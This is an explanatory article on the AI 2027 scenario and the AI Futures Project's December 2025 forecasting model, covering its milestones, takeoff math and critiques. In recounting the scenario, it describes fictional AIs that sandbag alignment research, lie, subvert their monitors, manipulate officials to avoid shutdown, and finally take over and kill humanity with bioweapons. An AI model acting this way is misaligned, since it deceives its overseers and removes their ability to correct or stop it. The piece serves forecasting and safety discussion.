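# What the December 2025 AI Futures update kept and dropped from the AI 2027 takeover story

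## AI 2027's takeover story, April 2025

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a scenario of how AI could overtake human ability by the end of 2027 and what might happen to humanity afterwards. It came out on 3 April 2025 with a set of research supplements. In one of its two endings, AI systems take over the world and kill humanity. In the other, a small committee of executives and officials keeps control of the most powerful AI. An AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. On 31 December 2025, the same group replaced its forecasting models with a new one that gives later dates.

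The group is the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research organisation that forecasts the future of AI. Its founder and executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, until 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he resigned, which risked millions of dollars in equity. Part of his reputation as a forecaster comes from a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", which anticipated chain-of-thought reasoning, American export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. His co-authors on *AI 2027* were the forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; the Harvard student Romeo Dean; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. They meant the scenario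 as a forecast, with "predictive accuracy" as their stated goal, and warned readers not to take either ending as a recommendation.

The AI 2027 team wrote the story forwards, one period at a time and without aiming at a particular ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Lifland said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what one would look like, and that the team wanted to fill that gap. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that part of the motive was to "wake up the world" to what AI companies were trying to build.

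A story with that much detail cannot be likely as a whole. Lifland said that the team tried to choose the most likely course on the big questions (timing, misalignment, the role of government) and then filled in details they knew were improbable. They also did not always pick the most likely event at each step. If the chance of some drastic event is 3% in any given month, a writer who always picks the most likely course will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over three years is about two in three. Lifland thought in hindsight that the team had probably included too few such events.

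### The milestones

The plot depends on AI taking over the work of AI research in stages. The team gave each stage a name and a threshold:

- A Superhuman Coder (SC) does a leading lab's coding better, faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, made this exact: with 5% of its computing power, the company could run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best engineer.
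- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for all the thinking involved in AI research, including the choice of experiments. It makes human researchers obsolete.
- A Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) is far better at AI research than the best human. Its lead over an SAR is twice the SAR's lead over an automated version of a typical lab researcher.
- Superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, set the bar at an advantage over the best professional twice as large as that professional's advantage over the median one.

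The December 2025 model uses two other labels. An Automated Coder (AC) can replace a leading lab's entire coding staff. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. The group uses TED-AI as its working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Superintelligence is a higher standard because it requires beating those experts by a wide margin.

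An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability when AIs do the research that improves AI. Takeoff is the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence. The team tracked the speed of both by the factor by which AI help speeds up research on AI software, which the scenario calls the "AI R&D progress multiplier", or more simply AI research uplift. With an uplift of 1.5, a lab gets as much done in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The measure leaves out growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of AI progress in the scenario, so an uplift of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster. Uplift is also relative to the speed of research without AI, so if human researchers would hit diminishing returns after five to ten years, AIs with an uplift of 100 would hit them in about 18 to 36 days.

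### Most likely year, median and final view

Forecasters can give several dates for the same milestone without contradicting themselves. Here is an invented forecast for the arrival of some future AI:

| Year of arrival | Model output | All-things-considered forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 7% |
| 2027 | 20% | 15% |
| 2028 | 15% | 13% |
| 2029 | 12% | 11% |
| 2030 | 8% | 9% |
| After 2030, or never | 35% | 45% |

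If the chances in the last row are spread thinly over many years, the model's modal (most likely) year is 2027. Its median date, when the cumulative chance of arrival reaches 50%, falls in 2029, because that chance is 45% at the end of 2028 and 57% at the end of 2029. The median is later than the mode because the technology can arrive only a little earlier than 2027 but could arrive decades later. Under this model, there is a 70% chance that the technology will not exist by the end of 2027, even though that is the most likely year.

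The right-hand column shows an all-things-considered forecast, which is what a forecaster might believe after deciding that the model leaves out some likely delays, such as a war or a shortage of chips. The modal year is still 2027, but the median has moved to 2030. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, lists one more number that can cause confusion, the date a model produces when every input is set to its median value. That date can differ a good deal from the median of the many simulations in which the inputs vary.

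The real forecasts of April 2025 had the same shape. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used two models to forecast the Superhuman Coder. One extended the trend in time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The other started from a research engineering benchmark and estimated how long it would take to close the remaining gaps between the benchmark and real work. Lifland's medians from the two models were 2027 and 2028, but his all-things-considered median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's final median was 2028. The median from three professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch was 2033. Still, 2027 was among the most likely years in every model-based forecast.

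### From automated coding to the end of humanity

With the scenario's own dates, the causal chain in *AI 2027* runs as follows:

1. AI automates coding. In early 2026 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, makes algorithmic progress 50% faster with the help of its model Agent-1. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and China steals a copy of it in February. In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, a Superhuman Coder. Its 200,000 copies match 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times their normal speed. The uplift reaches only 4, since cheap coding does little for the other parts of research.
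2. AI automates research, and progress accelerates. By June 2027 the uplift is 10, which amounts to a year of algorithmic progress every month. A few human researchers still contribute ideas and judgment. In September comes Agent-4, whose individual copies are better at AI research than any human. Some 300,000 of them run at about fifty times human speed, and OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week.
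3. The model becomes misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Agent-2 is mostly aligned. Agent-3 is dishonest where its training cannot check it, but it does not plot against the company. Agent-4 does. It holds back the alignment research that could expose it and plans a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.
4. The race with China discourages a pause. OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to Agent-3. The evidence is circumstantial, though, and the fictional Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind.
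5. The endings branch. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. In the race ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.
6. AI gains control. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which goes into use inside OpenBrain in November 2027 and soon advises the American government and military. Robot factories spread through special economic zones during 2028. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange a treaty under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them.
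7. AI kills humanity. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone and then sets them off with a chemical spray. Drones hunt down the survivors.

The committee's vote depends on the evidence against Agent-4. Agent-3, which tests Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if they had been using part of their ability to do those tasks badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and takeover where they don't belong, but the probes are prone to false alarms. Other experiments show that the company's methods would fail to remove scheming if a model had learned it, but not that Agent-4 has learned it. Executives who want to continue can therefore accurately say that the case against Agent-4 is unproven.

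The evidence is weaker than it might be because AI 2027 assumes that OpenBrain's models start reasoning in "neuralese" in March 2027. Neuralese consists of long strings of numbers that pass directly from one step of thought to the next, and humans cannot read it. Earlier models wrote their reasoning in words. According to a box in the copy of the scenario that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum with Kokotajlo's permission, the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". The authors expected the change to neuralese by April 2027 but knew of no leading company that had yet made it in its frontier models.

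Agent-5 gains its influence by ordinary means. It gives good advice, trades favours, produces evidence that suits its case and breaks the rules only when it is very sure of not getting caught. AI 2027 deliberately does not give it the power to talk anyone into anything, and argues that the plot would hold up even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist, because important people already want to believe that it is safe. Competition between the United States and China also adds much to its influence. In November 2027 China's leader, frightened by his own safety researchers' warnings, offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development, and the American president turns him down because the United States is winning. The following year Agent-5 tells the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the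 same argument in Beijing.

The chapter in which people die is titled "2030: Takeover", but the takeover, in the usual sense of the word, comes earlier. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their own future. At that point Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup but prefers not to, since humans might still be able to switch it off. By mid-2028 it has subverted the systems that monitor it, and officials almost always accept its recommendations. By late 2029 everyone knows that humans would lose a fight. The killing comes about two and a half years after December 2027, and for most of that time life is good, with the AIs curing most diseases and ending poverty.

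Lifland told AXRP that the AIs wait so long because they are in no hurry and want to be all but certain that they can survive without humans before they act against them. That requires power plants, chip factories and robots that run with no human labour. He also regarded the biological weapons as just one possible method. In his view, the outcome is overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything. Readers who find the final attack far-fetched therefore haven't answered the main argument, which is about how the AIs come to be in charge.

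### The slowdown ending

The two endings are the same up to the vote. In the slowdown ending the vote is also 6–4, but in favor of reassessing Agent-4. OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they can't easily coordinate anymore, and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. The researchers question isolated copies about their earlier work and catch them in contradictory lies, which is enough for OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, a model that reasons in English. Safer-1 has an uplift of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and it is still misaligned, but humans can read its thoughts and would notice a plot. OpenBrain uses Safer-1 to help develop Safer-2, which is aligned, by January 2028.

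The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months compared with the race ending, to April 2028. To stay ahead of China while OpenBrain retools, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of the company's main American rivals and sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. China's AI is misaligned in this ending too. In July 2028 it secretly makes a deal with the American AI, accepting a minority of space's resources and giving up any loyalty to China. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that the AIs have spent years planning, and countries begin to join a world government that carries the United Nations name but is plainly controlled by the United States.

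AI does not take over in this ending. The enlarged Oversight Committee controls the superintelligence. Its members are five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. The committee lets the 2028 election go ahead on mostly fair terms. The authors left open whether it later hands its power to democratic institutions or keeps it indefinitely, and they found both futures plausible. Alexander wrote more bluntly in his blog post *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that if alignment succeeds, power by default goes to a few dozen people at most. He thought this group would be too divided to be crushingly dictatorial, but that its rule could still fairly be called "technofeudalism".

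The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the other ending by asking what would most likely have kept humans in control from the same starting point. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried for some time to write a good ending that did not rely on solving alignment in two or three months, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that made a longer pause believable. In the published version, OpenBrain's staff cannot be sure that their methods have worked, but they turn out to be lucky.

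### Which parts had numbers behind them

*AI 2027* gives exact figures for almost everything, including how many robots factories produce each month. The calculations behind those figures vary greatly in quality, and the formal ones stop well before 2030.

The timelines forecast covered when the Superhuman Coder would arrive. For the steps after it, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed up the work. They assumed that the Superhuman Coder would arrive in March 2027, as in the story, and that the computing power used for training would not grow.

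| Event | Date in the race ending | Median in the takeoff forecast | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | none |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |
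| Last plausible chance of human control | December 2027 | none | none |
| AI kills humanity | mid-2030 | none | none |

The forecast's medians are close to the story's dates, but its ranges extend far beyond them. Even if a Superhuman Coder had existed in March 2027, the forecast left about a one in ten chance that superintelligence would not arrive this century. The April 2028 median also assumes that the coder arrives on the story's schedule, while Lifland's own median for the coder was 2030. He added a year to that to get his AGI median of 2031.

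The story followed only partly from the calculations. Lifland told AXRP that the compute forecast came early and went more or less straight into the scenario, but the timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning. The takeoff work did influence the spacing of the milestones. Moving the whole plot to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff half as fast, would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team made few such changes. Kokotajlo had set the date from his own median when drafting began in early 2024. In February 2025 the work of Lifland and Jurkovic helped to persuade him that 2028 was a better median, but the team kept the original date in the story.

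For the misalignment part of the story, the team wrote out several hypotheses about what an advanced AI might want, published them as a supplement on AI goals, and used the one it thought most likely. In that hypothesis, the AI comes to value things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge and influence, for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. That estimate covers which goals an AI would have, not when it would act on them. The committee's vote, the refusal of the Chinese offer and the sham treaty were based on tabletop exercises, expert comments and, beyond those, the team's own judgment.

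The growth of the robot economy, which fills most of the time between superintelligence and the killing, is based on a rough estimate. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team looked at how fast the United States converted car factories to build aircraft in the Second World War, and guessed that superintelligent managers could go perhaps five times faster. To explain the factor of five, he argued that the best industrialists build factories much faster than ordinary good managers, so humans are probably nowhere near the limit, and a superintelligence should beat the best of them by at least as much again. He admitted there was no actual data on this. Asked how much regulation and ordinary human slowness would delay the build-up, he answered "Enormously", and said this was why it takes a whole year in the story.

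None of the published calculations gave a date for an AI takeover. The timelines forecast ends with the Superhuman Coder and the takeoff forecast with superintelligence, while the supplements on computing power, security and AI goals cover other matters. The mid-2030 takeover date depends on the guess about robots and a second guess about how long a cautious AI would wait once it had enough of them. AI 2027 acknowledges that its later chapters in general also involve guesswork. It compares predicting the strategy of an AI more capable than the best humans to predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player. It tells a specific story because an abstract claim that the AI would find some way to win would, it says, have lost much of the project's value.

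### How confident the authors were in 2027

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their forecast was much better grounded through 2026 than afterward, because until then they could mostly extend existing trends. During 2027, the story's AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. They called this pace roughly their median guess, but thought it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. That estimate covers how long the change takes once it has begun. The box about the Superhuman Coder in Manuel's copy covers when it would begin, with author medians from 2028 to 2030 and modal years of 2027 or 2028. So every author thought a Superhuman Coder would probably arrive later than it does in the story.

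Alexander made the same point on the day of publication, under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and that other team members, including himself, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. They kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four-fifths of the futures the team thought possible. This is hard to reconcile with the scenario's opening lines, which call it the authors' "best guess". The two descriptions can both be true if the best guess is about the order and causes of events, not their speed, but a reader who saw only the title and first paragraph would not have known that.

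The forecasts moved later over the rest of 2025. In May Lifland revised his two models after feedback, and their medians for the Superhuman Coder went from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. In August Kokotajlo put his median for AGI at the end of 2029, and in November he said things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". In December Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement gained a disclaimer that it relied substantially on intuitive judgment because there was too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The December edits also disclosed a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the Superhuman Coder. The error had shifted one model's median by about nine months.

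On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's front page "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 "was our modal (most likely) year at the time of publication" and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". This was slightly simplified, since some authors had a modal year of 2028 for the Superhuman Coder. Lifland later told AXRP that the whole team had seen 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to the modal year. Their median years for AGI ranged from 2028 for Kokotajlo to 2031 for Lifland. In January 2026, after several newspapers had treated 2027 as a firm prediction, the AI Futures Project said that its members had never been confident that AGI would arrive that year.

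## The December 2025 model: later automation and a less certain intelligence explosion

At the end of 2025 the group replaced both of its April forecasts with a single simulation. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the future of AI research into three stages: AI automates coding, then automates the rest of AI research, and then improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence. Compared with the April models, it predicts that AI will automate coding several years later and that a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027* is less likely.

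The simulation tracks in detail only how well AIs can automate and speed up research on AI software. It converts the result "very roughly" into general milestones such as TED-AI and superintelligence. Some of its parameters come from data, and the rest are guesses. To produce a forecast, the group runs the simulation many times, drawing each parameter from a range of plausible values. Lifland and Kokotajlo each chose their own ranges, so the model has two sets of results. The published comparisons with April use Lifland's.

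### Automating coding

The forecast for the Automated Coder starts from time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR uses a collection of coding tasks to calculate each model's horizon at a 50% success rate and at a stricter 80%. On a logarithmic scale, the results since 2019 lie fairly close to a straight line. The simplest forecast extends that line until it reaches a horizon long enough for AI to replace a lab's coders.

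The AI Futures Project plots time horizon against effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. Lifland told AXRP that a calendar trend would break when the inputs start growing faster or slower. Investment, chip production and research staff can't keep growing at recent rates far into the 2030s. If the Automated Coder hasn't arrived by then, it could take much longer, which is one reason the forecasts have long tails. AI's help with research speeds progress up, but the effect was still small in the model at the end of 2025, with an uplift of about 1.1 under Lifland's median parameters.

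The model's most contentious choice is the shape of the time-horizon curve. METR's own extrapolation is exponential, so every doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the one before. The AI Futures Project thinks growth is more likely to be superexponential, with each doubling needing less effective compute than the last. It argues that AIs should eventually beat humans at tasks of every length, which would make their time horizon infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. Lifland also argues that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many new skills, while an AI that can finish a hundred-year project already plans and corrects its mistakes so well that it needs few new skills for a five-hundred-year project.

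In the April model, Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth a 45% chance each and assumed that each superexponential doubling would take 10% less time than the last. He now gives superexponential growth about a 90% chance and allows a wide range for its strength. He chose that range mainly by estimating how hard various jumps in task length would be, before seeing how his estimates affected the forecast. When Kokotajlo tried exponential growth with his own parameters, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also assumed the faster pace of recent years, with a doubling about every four months, the forecast was 2030.

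### Research taste and the intelligence explosion

An Automated Coder makes experiments quick to build, but someone still has to decide which are worth running, and the lab still needs computing power to run them. Lifland recalled that in the model, even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about fifteen times. The input behind that figure is very uncertain, with a 90% range from about 2 to 200.

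The second stage therefore covers research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and of learning from the results. In the model, a lab with five times better taste gets five times as much from each unit of computing power it uses for experiments. The group used surveys to set the taste of the very best human researchers at 3.7 times that of the median researcher. AI taste rises with effective compute, at a rate the group estimated from how quickly AIs had passed through the human range in other fields. As the AIs improve, they replace the researchers whose taste is worse than theirs. The lab's average taste rises slowly at first, then steeply once everyone relies on the AIs.

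How long this stage lasts depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the Automated Coder's taste is at the start, and how fast that taste improves. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches the best human's.

The group calls the third stage "the intelligence explosion", but reaching that stage doesn't guarantee one. In some runs, AI goes from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, progress fizzles out, and AI doesn't reach superintelligence until more computing power is available.

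### Why the Superhuman Coder moved from 2027 to 2031

With every parameter at Lifland's median value, the April time-horizon model gives a Superhuman Coder in January 2027. The December model gives December 2031. Both dates assume superexponential growth. With exponential growth the April model gives September 2028, which cuts the difference to about three and a quarter years. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference as follows:

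| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Less speedup from AI before the Superhuman Coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading lab's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute as an input to research, alongside labour | 1 year |

Most of the delay came from the forecasters finding fault with their own earlier work, and little of it from new evidence about AI. The group says that improvements to its modelling changed its views more than anything it had observed. Time horizons at the 80% success rate had grown more slowly than Lifland expected, which accounts for about 0.6 of a year, but that figure leaves out a strong result for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at the 50% success rate. Newspaper readers could easily mistake the later date for a sign that AI progress had disappointed.

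The largest correction concerned diminishing returns. Suppose AI permanently doubles the speed at which a lab does research. In the April model, the lab's software would then improve twice as fast for ever, an assumption the group hadn't realised it was making. But researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first, so each further gain takes more work. In the December model, the doubled effort speeds up progress at first, and then the growth rate drifts back towards its old level. The lab eventually has twice as much accumulated research as it would have had otherwise, which makes its software about nine times as efficient under Lifland's median parameters. Lifland told AXRP that, in an extreme case, even an AI with an uplift of a million would make very little progress if algorithms were already close to their theoretical limit.

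The April model also overestimated how much help AI would give on the way to the Superhuman Coder. It assumed that an AI halfway there, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide half of the eventual uplift on a logarithmic scale. If uplift is 1.1 today and a Superhuman Coder would bring it to 5, the halfway AI gives an uplift of about 2.3. The December model produces much lower intermediate values. About half of the difference came from a bug in the April code for interpolating between present-day AI and the Superhuman Coder, and the other half from choosing a more optimistic method. The April model also turned each bit of uplift into too much progress, so the two errors reinforced each other and brought the next improvement forward as well.

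The April model treated labour as the only input to software progress, so a lab with vastly more AI coders could do vastly more research. The December model also includes experiment compute. The coders have to share a limited supply of it, so adding more of them speeds up research less.

### Does each doubling come faster than the last?

Once AI has automated all of AI research, the speed of takeoff depends heavily on whether successive doublings of uplift get shorter. The AI Futures Project measures this with a ratio called *b*, the length of one doubling divided by the length of the previous one. Progress keeps accelerating if *b* is below 1, but each doubling takes longer than the last if *b* is above 1.

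Small differences in *b* add up quickly. In this illustrative example the first doubling always takes six months, so ten doublings take 6 × (1 − *b*¹⁰) / (1 − *b*) months (or simply 60 months if *b* is exactly 1):

| *b* | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17 months | 19 months | about a week |
| 1.0 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 6 months |
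| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 13 years | 2.6 years |

Ten doublings multiply uplift by about a thousand. At 0.7, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 20 months. That can't happen. The full simulation includes limits to intelligence, but the calculation of *b* leaves them out.

In April the group's median parameters gave a *b* of about 0.7. The December model has several sources of improvement, so the group isolates research taste by assuming no further help from coding or extra computing power. If better taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last, the result is a taste-only singularity. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an online comment about the same idea, describes an automated researcher that starts out as good as the top human experts and doubles its own taste twice. If the second doubling takes less time than the first, the doublings keep getting faster until conditions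 change. An AI with enough taste might not need new experiments at all, because it could infer what it needs from experiments people had already run.

Whether this happens depends on a contest between two quantities, which Lifland calls M and beta. M measures how much research effort a lab gains through better taste when its software becomes more efficient. Beta measures how much accumulated research the lab needs to make its software more efficient, and it is higher when ideas are harder to find. The ratio follows from them:

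*b* = 2^(beta/M − 1)

The December model's median values, 0.315 for beta and 0.248 for M, imply that a lab must multiply its accumulated research by about 2.4 to double its taste. After each doubling, the lab works twice as fast but needs 2.4 times as much work for the next one, which therefore takes 1.2 times as long. In the April model, each doubling required multiplying accumulated research by only about 1.4, which gave a *b* of 0.7. Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

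In the median case, there is no taste-only singularity. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the April model. The group also reports a 38% chance that the takeoff from Superhuman Coder to superintelligence is as fast as the April model's median, which was roughly a year. This second 38% covers the whole takeoff, including growing computing power and better coding, whereas the first covers only the effect of taste. A run can therefore have a *b* above 1 and still reach superintelligence quickly.

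The difference between the models is smaller than the change from 0.7 to 1.2 suggests. The April model held computing power fixed, so AI progress usually either exploded or stalled. The December model lets computing power grow, which makes both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely. The middle run has no taste-only singularity, but it still takes only about five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

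Early automation would also make a fast explosion more likely. Among simulations in which the Superhuman Coder arrives in 2027, 35% have a *b* below the April model's median value, about twice the share in all simulations. This is partly because the group assumed that AIs that learn coding quickly also tend to learn research taste quickly. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that early automation makes a fast takeoff more likely. He wrote that if automation comes late, labs will have built up so much computing power that takeoff could be extremely fast.

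### Where the forecasters disagreed with their model

Lifland expected automated coding to arrive later than the model predicted and the takeoff to be faster. He moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would come by about mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. He expected unknown mistakes in the model to make its forecast too early. He thought this had happened in April, when the model's median was December 2028 and his own was 2030, which later looked better to him. He also worried that labs might run short of data.

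His adjustments to takeoff were these:

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's final view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

The model leaves out the possibility that AI might speed up chip design and production or automate the wider economy. Lifland thought these would matter most if software improvements alone didn't cause an explosion, so he raised the three-year figure much more than the one-year figure. He also thought that labs with vast amounts of AI labour would move to research that needs less computing power. These adjustments more than offset his later date for the Automated Coder. According to the AI Futures Project, his median for that milestone is about a year and a half later than the model's, but his median for TED-AI is about a year and a half earlier.

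Kokotajlo also moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He considered this the best existing model of an intelligence explosion but trusted it "less when it comes to takeoff speeds" than on timelines, because so few people had studied takeoff speeds. He didn't trust it much on timelines either, but he trusted no other single method more. He intuitively expected the Automated Coder in less than five years but mostly deferred to the model's later date. In one version of the post he adds a year to the model's median, giving 2030, and in another he leaves the median unchanged. In both he widens the range, with a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even by 2050.

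### Criticism of the time-horizon forecasts

The best-known technical critique of the April forecast came in mid-2025 from titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. Titotal mainly criticized the superexponential curve. If the time horizon's first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then regardless of where it started. A Reddit user tested this by cutting the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a Superhuman Coder was still 2026, and the median was 2035.

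The AI 2027 team replied that it would have given such steep growth a much lower chance if AIs had started from that short a time horizon. That is a reasonable answer for the forecast as published, but it means the strength of the curve was a judgment about present-day AI rather than a finding from the data. To show how little the data could settle, Titotal fitted two different three-parameter curves to METR's measurements. Both fitted well, but one became infinite by 2030 while the other reached a time horizon of only a few months.

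Titotal also found problems in the other April model, which was based on a research engineering benchmark. The published explanation included a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation never used it. Instead, it used Lifland and Jurkovic's own estimates of when AI would match the best humans on the benchmark. Lifland said the curve had informed those estimates. Titotal then ran the formula for AI's effect on research speed backwards and found that it implied a much bigger speedup since 2022 than the forecasters believed had happened.

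The team paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes and corrected several of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their overall median, then edited their reply to say it plausibly would. By July, Lifland's AGI median had moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points, and that another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out problems earlier, but he thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. Titotal had argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on "shoddy toy models" and should make plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The team replied that its forecast was, unfortunately, the best available and challenged others to do better.

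The December model allows a wide range of strengths for superexponential growth, corrects its treatment of AI's effect on research and simulates the past as well as the future, but it remains very sensitive to the shape of the growth curve. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), found that changing the parameter for how much easier each doubling gets could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubted that anyone could estimate this parameter precisely, because the meaning of time horizon becomes unclear for very long tasks. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it needs less feedback than the person would. Kwa also thought that AI would automate enough coding to shift the bottleneck to experiments long before its horizon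 reached three years, let alone the 125 years that some settings of the model required.

Lifland largely accepts the point about sensitivity. He told AXRP that timelines forecasts will unavoidably depend on people's intuitions until forecasters can agree on a trend and on what level of it counts as an Automated Coder. He thinks METR's trend comes closer to this than any earlier one. Kokotajlo was "quite nervous" about relying on it so much. For example, METR seemed to have used more skilled people for its longer tasks, and he worried that by 2027 the tests would be too expensive to continue. He would have preferred to extrapolate measurements of how much AI speeds up coding, but such measurements hardly existed. They have also become harder to make, because programmers no longer want to work without AI for an experiment.

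Other readers of the December post questioned whether the recent pace could last. One argued that labs had got a temporary boost from rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and letting models use more computing power for each answer, and that neither could grow so fast for long. Kokotajlo's post gives a similar explanation for the speedup since 2024, and he thought a slowdown in the next year or two more likely than not. Lifland had allowed for this by assuming a current doubling time of 5.5 months, slower than the recent trend. He did not think that using more computing power for each answer explained most of the gains. He pointed out that on tasks that take humans two hours, an older model such as GPT-4o could hardly match GPT-5 however much computing power it used.

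Another commenter thought the group should have extrapolated from calendar time alone, because forecasters in 1990 who adjusted Moore's law for investment would probably have done worse than those who just extended it. A third commenter replied by citing a 2013 comparison of 62 technologies, in which extrapolating from cumulative production worked slightly better than extrapolating from time. The difference was small because production usually grows exponentially. The choice matters more for AI than for most of those technologies, since the AI Futures Project expects the growth of inputs to change a great deal.

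### Criticism of the software explosion

The forecast of what happens after full automation has even less evidence behind it. It depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves with effective compute, which Lifland told AXRP essentially nobody had studied in public. The group based its estimate on how quickly AIs passed through the human range in other skills, but research taste may improve at a different rate.

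Kwa questioned the formula for taste beyond the human range. Under the formula, each standard deviation above the median researcher multiplies the value of an AI's ideas by the same factor. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would therefore have ideas about fifty times as good as the median researcher's, and Kwa had no idea whether that was true. Lifland replied that the model also limits taste, so taste grows more slowly than this rule implies. The rule also held fairly well between good and top researchers in a survey of 12 people, though Lifland advised taking the survey with "a huge grain of salt". The survey covers only the human range, while the third stage of the model concerns taste beyond it.

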